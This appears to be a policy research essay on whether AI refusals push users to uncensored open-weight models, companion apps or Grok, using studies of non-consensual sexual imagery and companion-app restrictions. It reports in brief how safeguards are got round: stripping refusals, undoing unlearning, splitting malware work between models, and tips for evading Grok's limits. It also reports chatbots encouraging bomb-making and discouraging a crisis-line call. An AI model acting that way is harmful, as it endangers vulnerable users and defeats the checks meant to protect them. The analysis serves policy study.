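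An offender may use both uncensored and hosted models. Sokhansanj cites a demonstration in which a team produced basic malware with an uncensored model, then improved it with a more capable hosted model that still had its safeguards. The hosted model's refusals failed because the harmful part of the work had been done elsewhere and the rest looked like ordinary programming. If this is common, counting people who leave hosted models will miss much of the problem. A provider may still detect the second stage through monitoring.

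Altered models may also do more harm to the person using them. Samuel Hunter, who directs academic research at a US counterterrorism research centre, told NPR that he worried less about the information than about how some of these models cheer users on. He described a bubbly persona that praised the idea of making a bomb, and imagined its effect on someone with no other company. If a refusal sent such a person to an uncensored model, they could end up worse off than if they had dropped the request. Hunter was describing demonstrations, so how often this happens to real users is unknown.

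### What people give up by moving

People who switch to an open-weight model get one that is somewhat behind the best hosted models, historically by six to twelve months, according to the Financial Times. The gap matters less for tasks that don't need the newest model, such as writing an explicit story or a scam email. Today's open-weight models are better at both than the best hosted models were a few years ago.

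The lag between hosted and open-weight models matters more when people compete, as attackers and defenders do in computer security. Anthropic said in April 2026 that its hosted Claude Mythos model had found vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser. With a lag of six to twelve months, open-weight models would reach that level between October 2026 and April 2027. In the meantime, companies can use hosted models to find and fix their flaws, and security researchers told NPR that this may give them a lead over attackers who use open-weight models. A refusal that only pushes attackers to weaker tools can therefore still prevent some attacks, if defenders fix their flaws before those tools catch up.

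Most people who move to uncensored models lose more than a year of progress. Estimates of the lag compare the best open-weight models with the best hosted ones, but the best open-weight models are usually too large to run at home. In 10a Labs' data, 41% of the uncensored models have between 3 and 8 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights), compared with 671 billion for DeepSeek's R1. People can avoid this loss by renting a large uncensored model from a commercial service, but they give up the privacy of a home computer.

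Removing refusals seems to make a model's responses only slightly worse. In Sokhansanj's test, 2.6% of the altered models' responses were nonsense and 0.6% were errors, while the ordinary models produced neither. This matters little to someone who can ask again, although the test would not have detected fluent but wrong answers.

Developers can make uncensored versions of a model less useful by filtering its training data, because removing refusals does not add knowledge the model never learned. They can instead train a finished model to forget, but Bengio and colleagues report that people can undo this with fewer than 100 training examples. The biology filter that O'Brien and colleagues tested was far harder to undo.

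OpenAI removed dangerous material from the training data for gpt-oss, its family of open-weight models, according to The Irish Times. In the same article, Kawin Ethayarajh, who teaches applied AI at the University of Chicago, doubted that this makes a model safe, arguing that it could leave the model "naive" and unable to recognise malicious use. His criticism is partly valid for a hosted model, which can refuse if it recognises a threat, but it matters less for an uncensored model, which would probably help anyway.

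The filter didn't stop people from adopting gpt-oss. By May 2026, its two sizes had 106 million downloads in total. Six months after its release, the larger model had about 20 times as many downloads as the tenth most popular model of similar size had at the same age, according to Lambert and Brand. Almost nobody built on Stable Diffusion 2, which also had filtered training data, but its filter removed something that many image-makers wanted. Very few people who download a language model want help with a biological weapon, so OpenAI could remove that knowledge without losing many users.

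Hacking is harder to filter without harming ordinary programming. Moonshot's filter only weakened the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, so someone who strips out the refusals still gets a better hacking tool than Moonshot's previous model would have given them.

Filtering training data is least effective against the uses that probably draw most users to uncensored models. Erotic role-play and scam messages require fluent, persuasive writing, and a developer can't remove that ability and still have a useful chatbot. Whether these users move therefore depends almost entirely on the rules of the services they already use.

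## Companion chatbots that cut off sexual chat or younger users

A companion chatbot plays a lasting character, such as a friend, a romantic partner or a figure from a story, and some users talk with the same one for years. The apps are popular with teenagers and for erotic role-play. Several companies have abruptly withdrawn sexual chat or shut out younger users. Because the companies run the models, users could not keep the old version, unlike Stable Diffusion's users. They had to accept the change, find a way around it, switch to another chatbot or stop.

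### AI Dungeon and Replika

AI Dungeon is a text adventure game in which a language model continues whatever story the player types. In April 2021 its developer, Latitude, added a filter to stop sexual stories about children. OpenAI, whose GPT-3 model wrote the game's text, had asked Latitude to act. Players complained that the filter also reacted to phrases like "8-year-old laptop", and that staff could read the private stories it flagged. Some cancelled their subscriptions.

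People from the game's community then built NovelAI, a paid rival that opened in June 2021 and promised to leave private stories alone. Its early models were fine-tunes of open-weight models with 6 billion parameters or fewer, while GPT-3 had 175 billion, so players who moved accepted a much weaker model. It is unknown how many moved, or how many of them wanted the banned stories and how many were only tired of the filter's mistakes. Latitude later switched the game to other companies' models.

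Replika, an app that gives each user a single chatbot companion, had more than 30 million registered users by 2024 (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026, *Disrupted Companionship*). In February 2023 its maker, Luka, removed erotic role-play, in which the user and the companion act out sexual scenes in text, without warning. Italy's data protection authority had just ordered Luka to stop processing Italian users' data, partly because of risks to children. Users could still talk to the same companion, but it now deflected sexual advances.

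Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues studied how users reacted. According to Do and colleagues' summary, users felt that their companion had become someone else and mourned it, and their mental health got worse, even though they could still talk to it. This attachment probably makes people angrier about a restriction but less likely to switch chatbots. A user refused by ChatGPT can paste the same question into another chatbot in seconds, while a Replika user who leaves loses a character they share a long history with.

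In late March Luka let anyone who had joined before February 1 return to the earlier version. People who joined later could not, and that June the company launched Blush, a separate app for romance. The reversal came after only seven weeks, so the episode can't show how many people would eventually have left. But it created two groups on one app, one with erotic role-play and one without. Only Luka has the records to compare how long each group stayed. That comparison would give a rough idea of how much the restriction shortened people's use, although those who joined early were probably keener to begin with.

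### Character.AI's filter and its ban on younger users

Character.AI lets people invent characters and talk to ones made by other users. Its safety filter blocks explicit sexual chat, and users have complained about this for years. *Technically Love* (Chang, Huh–Yoo and Razi, 2026) quotes a user who asked whether the company had tightened the filter. A month earlier the character had agreed to sex, the user said, but now "I could not even kiss her neck".

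Character.AI grew despite its filter on explicit chat, reaching 20 million monthly users by February 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs*. It might have grown faster without the filter, but there was no unfiltered version to compare it with. Still, many people were willing to use a companion app that refused explicit chat, even though apps that allowed it were easy to find.

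The company restricted teenagers' access in stages. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued it over the death of her 14-year-old son, who had killed himself after months of intimate conversations with its chatbots. The company introduced a version for teenagers that limited romantic and other mature chat. On October 29, 2025 it announced that under-18s would lose open-ended chat by November 25. Until then, it limited them to two hours of chat a day at first, and then to less (Fortune, 2025).

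Character.AI said it was responding to news reports and regulators' questions about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly", according to Harrison Dupré in *Character.AI, Accused of Driving Teens to Suicide, Says It Will Ban Minors*. She notes that the announcement did not mention the lawsuits. The company planned to use its own tool to identify users under 18 from their chats and connected accounts.

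Character.AI's ban had exceptions. Some of the heaviest young users got a few more weeks of hour-long chats, according to Jones's *Teens are upset that they can't speak to Character.AI chatbots anymore*. Under-18s could also keep their accounts and use other features, including a new one called Stories, according to the Kentucky Attorney General's lawsuit against the company.

A year later the site was smaller but earned more.

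| | Before the ban | After the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly users | 20 million (February 2025) | about 12 million (October 2026) |
| Monthly revenue | about $2.5 million (2025) | $5.3 million (August 2026) |
| Monthly computing cost | $10 million (2025) | about $7 million (January to August 2026) |

Monthly users fell by 40%, but the ban probably explains only part of the drop. Infobae's *Character.AI será vendida en una subasta por quiebra* (2026) reports figures that a group of US states took from court documents. Of more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million belonged to people who had given an age under 18. If a tenth of the 20 million monthly users were under 18 and all of them left, the ban would account for 2 million of the 8 million users lost. The real share of under-18s was probably higher, since many children give a false age when they sign up. But some probably stayed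 for the other features or by passing as adults.

The company made other changes in the same period, introducing advertising in mid-2025 and charges for extra features in early 2026. 404 Media's *‘Lobotomized’: Character.AI Is Showing What AI Enshittification Looks Like* describes users openly protesting by May 2026. They objected to new content filters and intrusive age checks, but also to advertisements, limits on free use and the replacement of models they liked. One called the new model "lobotomized". Users set up several new forums to resist the changes or look for alternatives. Monthly totals therefore can't show how many people left because of the filter rather than the advertisements.

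The people who remained spent an average of about two hours a day on the site, according to the court documents. Around the time of the ban, the company said its daily users averaged 70 to 80 minutes. If it calculated both figures the same way, casual users were more likely to leave than heavy ones.

### Where the teenagers went

Traffic figures exist for adult websites that introduced age checks, but there are no comparable figures for the teenagers who lost Character.AI. Similarweb, the traffic-tracking company whose figures Jones used, does not report on under-18s. Its data for August to October 2025 show that 52% of Character.AI's American web visitors were aged 18 to 24, against 26% for ChatGPT, and that the site's visitors came back 26 times a month. Teenagers with a similar habit would have had a strong reason to look for a replacement.

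Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, studied 3,930 Reddit posts that a language model had classified as likely to come from people aged 13 to 17. Some of the posts discuss changes to the apps. But the study sorted posts by topic and did not measure how many teenagers switched apps, which would require following the same teenagers from one app to another.

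When a company ends open-ended chat for teenagers, it hopes they will do something else with the time, but they can also give a false age, switch to another companion app or turn to a general chatbot. A teenager who passes as an adult gets the adult version of the same service, which has fewer protections than the teenage version the company removed. One who moves to a smaller app may find no protections at all.

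Meta has restricted what minors can do with its chatbots, and ChatGPT has a separate version for teenagers, so the largest alternatives are also limiting younger users. This should lower the share who move, as in the earlier example of two companies that both restrict. The obvious exception is small apps that have little to lose from allowing these users.

### What the bankruptcy shows

Character.AI's owner, Character Technologies, filed for bankruptcy protection on October 12, 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). The causes its chief executive gave to the court did not include the filter that had annoyed users for years or the later exclusion of its youngest users, though the bankruptcy may look like a result of those restrictions.

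KQED's *Your Chatbot Just Went Bankrupt. What Happens Now to Your User Data?* (2026) reports that Colin Adams, in a sworn declaration, cited high legal costs, the struggle to become profitable and potential investors' worries about lawsuits. He also told the court that 46 states and territories were investigating the company. Spider's Web's *Serwery pożarły ich żywcem. Upadek, który obnaża brutalną prawdę o biznesie AI* (2026) adds from the same papers that the technology was expensive to run and that the company had struggled to make money from the start. Neither account lists the ban on under-18s or the filter among the causes of the bankruptcy.

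Character.AI's finances support Adams's account. The company spent $13.8 million a month on computing in 2024, well before the ban, and had cut this to about $7 million by 2026, partly by simplifying its models. Revenue rose over the same period. The best month for revenue was August 2026, nine months after the ban, according to Business Today's *Character.AI bankruptcy explained* (2026). The company was still losing $8 million to $9 million a month.

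Finance.ua's *Первый громкий крах ИИ-стартапа. Почему Character. ai продают* (2026) puts Character.AI's August revenue at about 44 cents per monthly user and its computing costs alone at 58 cents. On average, the company therefore lost 14 cents on each user before paying staff or lawyers. Losing a teenager who chatted for hours without a subscription may have saved it money. These averages can mislead, since some teenagers paid and all could see advertisements, but a company in this position has little reason to fear losing users who pay nothing.

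Lawsuits did more obvious damage, and many of them concern what the chatbots told children before the ban. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt*, describes a site that claimed to be safe for users aged 13 and over while hosting characters devoted to suicide. One of them discouraged her team from calling a crisis line. Investors feared the litigation. Character.AI approached 28 possible partners, but only one made an offer, and it proved unworkable. If the company's rules contributed to its failure, the evidence suggests that weak protection in its early years mattered more than strict rules later. However, stricter rules from the start might have slowed the growth that first attracted investors.

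On December 2, 2026, the company announced that a new company, Smirks and Pangs, had won the bidding for the app. CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash* puts the bid's total value at $32 million. The court is due to consider the sale on December 7 and 8. The buyer will not receive the accounts of under-18s, so even if it lifted the ban, those users could not get their old characters and chats back. It would receive adult users' chat histories, a transfer that state governments have opposed. That gives adults a reason unrelated to filters to prefer a model on their own computer.

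### Another app or a model at home?

Two studies from 2026 describe where users of companion chatbots go when a company restricts its service. Chang and colleagues used keyword and language rules to search 1.4 million Reddit posts for people describing their own romantic or sexual relationships with AI. They kept 3,292 posts by 2,817 people in 24 forums, written between July 2017 and August 2025. A program grouped the posts by subject, and three reviewers read a sample from each group to name it.

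About a quarter of the posts (847) concerned the companies' rules, especially filters on sexual chat. Some people were frustrated that they couldn't understand the rules or reach the staff. Several of them left an app but did not give up intimate companion AI altogether. Posters often recommended alternatives to each other, mostly because they allowed more erotic freedom. Few of those who complained about unclear rules thought this was reason enough to give up companion apps.

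So the typical move in these posts is from one companion app to another. Chang and colleagues do not say how common such moves were, and their data could not show this because 91% of posters posted only once and 97% posted in a single forum. The posts stop in August 2025, so they cannot cover the ban on under-18s.

Many apps in China changed at once. In April 2026 five state agencies issued rules for chatbots that offer sustained emotional interaction. The rules, which took effect on July 15, forbid companies to encourage emotional dependence or to offer minors virtual partners or relatives. They did not require closures, but several large providers restricted or retired user-made characters, while other services stayed open with changes.

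Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Companions Disappear*, searched the Chinese social network RedNote for reactions between April 10 and August 10. From 1,556 posts that a language model had classified as relevant, they drew 120 at random, with rules to ensure a spread of dates, lengths and comment counts. By the time they collected the discussions, 31 posts had disappeared, including 14 of the 34 posted after the closures. They closely analysed the remaining 89 posts, along with their 1,425 comments and 2,005 replies.

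Many users tried to move their companion to another service. They copied out its description and their chat history, asked it to summarise its personality, then tested whether the new version remembered them. Some users recognised their companion at once. Others felt they were talking to a stranger, and one described it as losing a lover for the second time. Some users deleted the apps, cancelled their subscriptions or said goodbye.

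A less common option was to rebuild the companion on a home computer. Users who tried it mentioned the equipment and maintenance, and the difficulty of making the companion send messages unprompted. In one discussion, a user who was advised to try it replied that they had no computer. Others built their own interface but connected it to a company's model over the internet, and a commenter warned that the company could cut this off as well.

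The obvious alternative for users of Doubao, a chatbot from the Chinese company ByteDance, was Maoxiang, a role-play app from the same company. Some people called those who moved there traitors. One person suspected that ByteDance had retired the characters on Doubao partly to steer people to Maoxiang. Yuan and colleagues treat this as an opinion, not as evidence of the company's motives. ByteDance keeps the users who leave the restricted Doubao for Maoxiang.

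Neither study estimates how many people did each thing, and both rely on people who cared enough to post. Still, the accounts match what happened after AI Dungeon added its filter. People who left mostly looked for another hosted service with looser rules, and few installed a model themselves. One reason is that hosted services are more convenient, especially for the many companion users who chat on a phone.

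Open-weight models still matter because many hosted apps run on them. NovelAI did in 2021, and Character.AI stopped developing its own models and came to rely on free ones from DeepSeek, Meta and others. Open-weight models make it cheap to start an app with looser rules, and users who move there may never know which model they are talking to.

A hosted app can also lose the freedom that attracted people to it. Do and colleagues list several cases. Apple's App Store removed SpicyChat, so its users had to use its website, and Janitor AI lost access to a model because of the supplier's terms. The companion app Soulmate closed in 2023 with about a week's notice, and a study of 58 of its users found that some tried to recreate their companion elsewhere. People who move to another app still depend on app stores, model suppliers and regulators, which can restrict them again.

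### The harm a restriction can do

Some users may move elsewhere after a sudden restriction, and some find the restriction itself painful. Do and colleagues compiled a list of 30 changes at 19 services between February 2023 and May 2026 that interrupted people's relationships with AI companions. Companies made half of these changes for safety or legal reasons and most of the rest for commercial reasons.

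For 19 of the changes, the researchers collected 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments from forums about the services, from 90 days before each change to 14 days after it. They used programs to classify each one for signs of distress. They then used a statistical model to compare the trend before each change with what followed, with three unrelated forums (about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa) included to account for wider shifts in mood.

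On average, the odds that a post expressed suicidal thoughts rose by 11.5% when the change came. The odds rose by 10.1% for anxiety and 5.8% for stress, which then eased. These increases are modest. If 2% of posts had expressed suicidal thoughts before the change, about 2.2% would have done so afterwards. The estimate for suicidal thoughts is uncertain, and its plausible range includes no change.

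The increase in the odds of suicidal expression was 46% larger after changes that took away a way of relating to the companion, as Replika's did, than after changes that left the relationship intact. Loneliness rose more when the company offered no practical help, such as a way to export conversations or keep using an older model for a while.

These results give some support to the claim that restrictions make matters worse, because the distress is a harm whether or not users move to another chatbot. They are weaker than they look, however, because Do and colleagues mostly chose changes that had already provoked complaints, and they measured moods in a forum for two weeks, not the health of individuals. They also could not measure the harm that the changes prevented, for example among children who stopped confiding in a chatbot. The narrower practical lesson is that a company can make a restriction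 less painful by announcing it early and helping people leave.

### ChatGPT's adult content

Some people also use general chatbots as companions. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025, some users protested that they had lost a friend. Others later objected when ChatGPT began sending emotionally sensitive conversations to a different model.

On October 14, 2025, two weeks before Character.AI announced its ban, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from December. OpenAI missed that date. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that the company had shelved the plan indefinitely.

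The plan would have been a useful test of displacement in reverse. If adults had left companion apps for ChatGPT once it allowed erotica, that would have suggested that its refusals had sent many of them to those apps. If they had stayed, it would probably have been for other reasons, such as the characters or the price.

It also depended on telling adults from children. An age check that mistakes an adult for a child wrongly restricts the adult, who then has a reason to go elsewhere, and a check that mistakes a child for an adult gives the child access to erotica.

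## Sexual images of real people: which tools are used, and what bans changed

Most people who leave a companion app over its rules want something legal. People who make non-consensual sexual images (NCII) do serious harm, so it matters more whether a restriction stops them or only moves them to another tool. They are also easier to study than most people with harmful aims, such as fraudsters, because some of them post their work on public forums, where researchers can count the images and estimate which model produced them.

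### Tracing images to the models that made them

Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, collected 41 days of posts, from late January to early March 2026, in a forum section where people ask strangers to make sexual images of someone. They classified 24,105 of the 49,874 images and videos as AI-generated sexual content. This total includes 15,902 images that they identified with several detection programs. It also includes all 8,203 videos that they could process, because nearly all of a sample of 200 were AI-generated and sexual.

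To work out which models people had used, the researchers ran the files through a commercial detector, which gives each possible source model a confidence score. They credited each image to the model with the highest score. For each video, they tested five random frames and used the majority result.

Of the images Cui and colleagues traced, about 42% came from the Stable Diffusion family, which includes SDXL, and 15.3% from Flux. Among videos, 66.5% came from Alibaba's Wan and 7.3% from HunyuanVideo. All of these are open-weight models. They saw only a small number of cases on the forum where people tricked a restricted hosted model into making such images.

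The exact percentages are uncertain. The researchers checked several of their other programs against human labels, but report no test of how often the detector picks the right model. They also credited each image to the detector's top candidate, even when confidence was low. The fine-tunes that forum members shared provide a partial check. Of 4,216 fine-tunes, 35.9% were for SDXL and 29.5% for Flux. Both models are prominent among the images and the fine-tunes, although Flux's share of the fine-tunes is about twice its share of the images.

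A bigger problem is that the researchers had to leave out 2,363 altered photographs, about 15% of the images. They traced only images that a model had generated in full, because the detector tends to mistake altered photographs for genuine ones. But "nudify" services, the websites and apps that undress people in pictures, work by altering photographs, and the hosted chatbot Grok did the same in January 2026. Hosted tools are therefore probably more common in NCII than among the traced images. The forum also under-represents them because someone who can get an image from an app doesn't need to ask a stranger for one.

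The requests are better evidence about friction. Forum users made 16,876 requests in the 41 days, and Cui and colleagues found a matching reply to only 22.6% of them. The true figure is higher, because they matched requests to replies mainly by comparing faces, which fails when a face is unclear, and some people may have replied privately. Even so, three and a half years after Stable Diffusion came out, thousands of people were still asking strangers to make these images, and most apparently got no answer on the forum. The software was free, so they probably lacked the skill, equipment or patience to use it.

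They depended on a much smaller group. The researchers identified 61 users who posted under a name and had shared at least five items. These users produced about a fifth of the collection, and one of them produced 780 items. Requests peaked when that user opened new threads, so some of the demand seems to follow the supply. But about 91% of posts were anonymous, so the other four fifths of the collection could have come from a few dozen people or several thousand. Seventeen of the 61 also taught others how to make the images, which would make the forum less dependent on any one of them over time.

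None of this shows that refusals drove people to open-weight models. Some makers may have tried a hosted chatbot first, but others probably went straight to the models that forum users recommended.

### Video models

Kamachee and colleagues counted search results to estimate which video models people use for sexual content. They chose ten families of open-weight video models, each with more than 10,000 monthly downloads on Hugging Face in October 2025. They searched for each family in three ordinary Reddit forums about AI images and three sexual ones. They also searched Civitai and a site that archives its content, with the adult filter on and off.

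They then divided each model's share of the results in the sexual Reddit forums by its share in the ordinary ones. Wan, for example, had 40.1% and 15.8%, a ratio of 2.54. A ratio above 1 means that a model appears in sexual material more than its general popularity would predict. The table gives the ratios for seven of the ten models, along with what each developer reported about preventing sexual misuse.

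| Model | Ratio on Reddit | Ratio for models on Civitai and the archive | What the developer reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.x | 2.54 | 1.50 | One sentence on filtering the training data |
| Stable Video Diffusion | 1.90 | 0.89 | Ban on NCII in the licence |
| HunyuanVideo | 0.70 | 0.67 | Ban on NCII in the licence |
| CogVideoX | 0.08 | 0.85 | Unspecified filtering and tests |
| Mochi 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | Nothing |
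| LTX-Video | 0.04 | 2.33 | Nothing |
| Cosmos | 0.01 | 0.83 | Tests for sexual content, ban in the licence |

Wan has the highest ratio on Reddit, although Alibaba reported scoring all the training data for NSFW content and filtering out what was inappropriate. Kamachee and colleagues asked Alibaba for details and got no reply. They conclude that the filter was not a strong safeguard. That is likely, but hobbyists could also have added back what a good filter removed, as they can with image models.

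The table is little evidence that a developer's precautions determine how much sexual use its model attracts. Mochi 1's developer reported no precautions, and the model has almost the lowest ratios. But the developers reported so little that the comparison is weak evidence either way.

Quality and popularity probably matter more. Kamachee and colleagues also counted videos on Civitai and found that 90.6% of the SFW ones and 94.1% of the NSFW ones were made with Wan, a ratio of only 1.04, so people there used it for almost all videos of both kinds. Hobbyists had ignored the filtered Stable Diffusion 2, but they already had an unfiltered version they liked. If Wan's filter did remove much, they evidently thought the model was good enough to retrain.

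Search results are a rough measure because they build up over the years, which favours older models, and because a short name like "Wan" can turn up in unrelated posts. Stable Video Diffusion, an older model, had the largest share of results in the sexual Reddit forums, but in Cui and colleagues' tracing Wan ranked first and HunyuanVideo second. Kamachee and colleagues could not lawfully or ethically search for abusive videos, so they had to assume that a model's use for sexual content in general indicates its use for abuse. Much sexual content is lawful, but for Wan the forum tracing supports the assumption.

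### Grok

In November 2025 Kamachee and colleagues also applied their Reddit method to Grok Imagine, a hosted tool whose maker, xAI, deliberately allows sexual videos. xAI is Elon Musk's AI company, which also makes the Grok chatbot and owns the social network X. Grok Imagine accounted for 12.7% of the results in the sexual forums, but its ratio was 0.58, well below Wan's.

A much larger case began a few weeks later with Grok, which has an account on X. Anyone could ask it there to alter a picture, and it posted the result publicly. In late December users began asking it to undress women and children in photographs. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, used data from a company that collects posts on X. They found that Grok produced more than 4.4 million images between December 31 and January 8, about 14 times the 311,762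 it produced in the nine days before.

Two organizations have estimated how many of these images were sexual. The New York Times, where Conger and colleagues work, ran 525,000 of the images through two AI models, one to find pictures of women and another to judge whether they were sexual, and reporters checked a selection by hand. The newspaper estimated that at least 1.8 million images, or 41% of the total, were sexualized images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a random sample of 20,000 images and found that 65% were sexualized. From this, it estimated about 3 million sexualized images over 11 days, including about 23,000 of children. The estimate for children is based on 101 images in the sample.

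The campaign group's figure is higher partly because it covers a longer period and includes men and children. The group also counted anyone in underwear or swimwear, so most of the 3 million may not have shown nudity. Neither estimate separates pictures made with the person's consent from those made without it, although many victims protested publicly.

Use of Grok for such images surged when it allowed them, even though free image models that could make them had been available for more than three years. This suggests that a great many people had wanted to make such images, or were at least willing to, but had not bothered to install a model or pay a nudify service. Grok was free and built into an app they already used. For people like them, d in the displacement formula (the share of use that moves when a service refuses) was probably low.

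But Grok's restrictions had been weak for months before the surge. 404 Media reported in May 2025 that Grok would remove women's clothes from photos in public replies on X, and no comparable surge followed. According to Conger and colleagues, interest rose sharply on December 31, after Musk posted an image Grok had made of him in a bikini. So publicity mattered as well as the weak restrictions, and some of the surge was a fad that might have faded without any new rules. Part of the attraction for people who wanted to humiliate someone was that Grok replied in public, which a model run at home doesn't do.

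Grok is also hard to compare with earlier tools. Genevieve Oh, an independent researcher, counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressing images an hour from Grok's account over one day in early January. The other five leading AI undressing websites averaged 79 an hour, according to The Star's *Musk's Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026). Even if that average is for each site, Grok produced about 17 times as many as the five combined.

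That comparison leaves out private use, which may be very large. Kamachee and colleagues cite an estimate by the network-analysis company Graphika that 34 services for making NCII had over 24 million unique visitors in September 2023. If one in ten visitors made a single image, that would be 2.4 million images in a month. Grok's output was the most visible, but it may not have exceeded everything people were making in private. The public counts show that Grok's output rose steeply, and nobody has reported a matching fall elsewhere.

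### What happened when X tightened the rules

The number of sexual images was still rising just before X acted. Oh counted 7,751 in one hour on January 7, 16.4% more than in an hour two days earlier, according to NBC News' *Elon Musk's X limits some sexual deepfakes after backlash*. On January 8, X limited Grok's image tools on the network to paying subscribers. A week later, it said it would no longer let anyone use Grok's account to put real people in revealing clothing.

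Conger and colleagues report that the paywall significantly reduced the number of images, but do not give the new total. It can be roughly estimated from *Grok Unleashed Updated*, a follow-up by AI Forensics, a European group that investigates online platforms. Verified users (mostly subscribers) made 22% of Grok's images on X before the paywall and virtually all of them afterwards. Around half of the images showed people in minimal clothing in late December, but less than 10% did by January 13 and 14.

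If subscribers kept making images at the old rate and nobody subscribed just to use the tool, the total number of images would have fallen by 78%. The share showing minimal clothing also fell from a half to a tenth, so the number of such pictures on X would have fallen by about 96%. These assumptions are generous, since a few people surely did subscribe to use the tool, but the fall would still be over 90% if subscribers had doubled their output. The share showing minimal clothing had already dropped before X announced its stricter rule on January 14.

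These figures cover only what Grok posted on X. People could still get round X's rule by switching to Grok's website or separate app. They stayed with the same company and lost only the public audience. The app did not require a subscription at first, according to Bloomberg Government's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that the website and app could produce far more explicit images than Grok did on X.

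It is not known how many people did this. Desmarais (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images*, reports that a think tank found nudity or sexual activity in an overwhelming majority of the user-generated Grok content it analysed from mid-January. That is a share of one sample, so the total number of such images could have fallen a great deal while the share stayed high. The share would even have risen if casual users left and committed ones stayed.

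After X announced the new limits, nine Reuters reporters ran dozens of prompts and Grok still produced sexualized images, according to Malwarebytes' *Grok continues producing sexualized images after promised fixes* (2026). Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* reports that people on Telegram were swapping tips for getting the results they wanted. In April, NBC News found dozens of AI-generated sexual images of real women that users had posted on X over the previous month.

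These reports show that c, the share of use that gets round the restriction, was above zero. Reporters who set out to test a limit can't measure how often ordinary users get past it. NBC News found dozens of images in a month, compared with thousands an hour in January. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because NBC looked for examples and did not count every image, but images on the January scale would have been hard to miss. On X itself, the restriction probably worked for most users, though some images still got through.

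It is much less clear what people did elsewhere. Comparing the number of requests before and after January 8 on the forum that Cui and colleagues studied would have been a good test, but their data collection began on January 27.

### Civitai's ban on models of real people

Before 2025, Civitai was the main place to find fine-tunes made to depict a particular person. Hawkins and colleagues found 34,439 models there tagged "Celebrity", with about 14.9 million downloads in total. Uploaders added almost 2,400 in December 2024 alone. Civitai's rules prohibited suggestive images of real people, but this mainly affected the sample pictures on its pages, so a model that could produce sexual images of an actress was allowed if its sample pictures were not suggestive.

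In May 2025, after new laws and pressure from payment companies, Civitai banned models designed to recreate a real person's likeness. 404 Media called the ban a "major blow" to the people making such images. They worked together to save the models and re-uploaded more than 5,000 to Hugging Face.

Hugging Face's written rules were stricter, since they already prohibited content published without the consent of the people in it. Hawkins and colleagues had found fewer than 200 models of real people among the fairly popular ones they checked there. Kamachee and colleagues report that Hugging Face was slow to remove the newly arrived models, and some stayed up for nearly five months despite repeated requests.

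The 5,000 models are about a seventh of the "Celebrity" models that Hawkins and colleagues had counted on Civitai. The true share is probably lower, because uploaders had several months after that count to add more models before the ban. If Hugging Face had been the only other source, the ban would have removed most of the supply.

But one archive site keeps copies of models removed elsewhere. Cui and colleagues collected links to 1,451 fine-tuned models that their publishers described as NSFW, and 98.7% of the links led there. Almost all the models on the site had first appeared on Civitai or Hugging Face. The original hosts had deleted 63% of them at least once, but people could still download them.

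The 63% figure is the share of surviving models that a host had deleted. The researchers counted only links that still worked, so their collection left out any model that had disappeared everywhere. The share of deleted models that survive could therefore be much higher or much lower than 63%. Still, the finding shows that deletion often fails to remove a file from circulation.

A surviving file matters less if few people find it. The 14.9 million downloads came from a site where hobbyists were already browsing for other things, while people have to know about the archive to visit it. Download counts from before and after the ban would show how much this reduced use, but nobody seems to have published them.

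The ban may also have reduced the supply of new models. Hawkins and colleagues found that 2,804 people had uploaded "Celebrity" models. Half had uploaded only one, while one user had uploaded 975. People who made one model and shared it where they already had an account may not have bothered to find another site. But the most active uploaders had collections to protect, which gave them a good reason to help rescue the models.

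Even a ban that worked perfectly would mostly protect famous women, because they are the people these fine-tunes usually depict. In the images Cui and colleagues traced, SDXL accounted for 36.4% of those showing celebrities and 18.2% of those showing anyone else, a difference they attribute to the ready-made fine-tunes of famous people. Private individuals made up about 56% of the targets on the forum and 75% of the people in the requests. Makers can depict a private individual without a fine-tune of that person, so the ban did little to protect the classmates and colleagues whom people increasingly target.

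### When a large site closes

One of the best-known websites for sexual deepfakes opened a week after Reddit banned a forum for the same material. It shut down in the same month that Civitai announced its ban, saying a critical service provider had cut it off. A week before the shutdown, on April 28, 2025, the US House of Representatives had passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a federal crime to publish NCII, including AI-generated images, and requires platforms to remove it on request.

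In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) examined whether activity moved to three other sites. They counted weekly posts from November 2024 to September 2025 in the sections most likely to contain AI-made NCII. They estimated what would have happened otherwise with a method called synthetic control. For each section, they weighted the site's other pornographic sections so that their combined posts rose and fell with that section's before April 28, then used the combination to predict the following months.

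All three sites had more activity than predicted. Website A, a large forum, had on average 737 more posts a week than predicted in its section for fakes, and 111 more newly active contributors. Website B, an image-sharing site, had about 103 more posts a week with the "AI-generated" tag and 11 more contributors. The third site, the request forum that Cui and colleagues later studied, had about 3,294 more posts a week. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro read 1,000 opening posts from that forum and found that 86.1% were requests for AI-made NCII.

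They then checked whether such gaps could arise by chance by repeating the calculation for each of the other sections, as if it had been the affected one. Website A's section for fakes had the largest break of the 27 sections tested. The request forum's section also had the largest break, but only ten sections were tested there, so it had a one in ten chance of ranking first by luck. Website B's "Fakes" and "Celebrities" sections showed no significant change, but that may only be because users had started to tag their posts differently.

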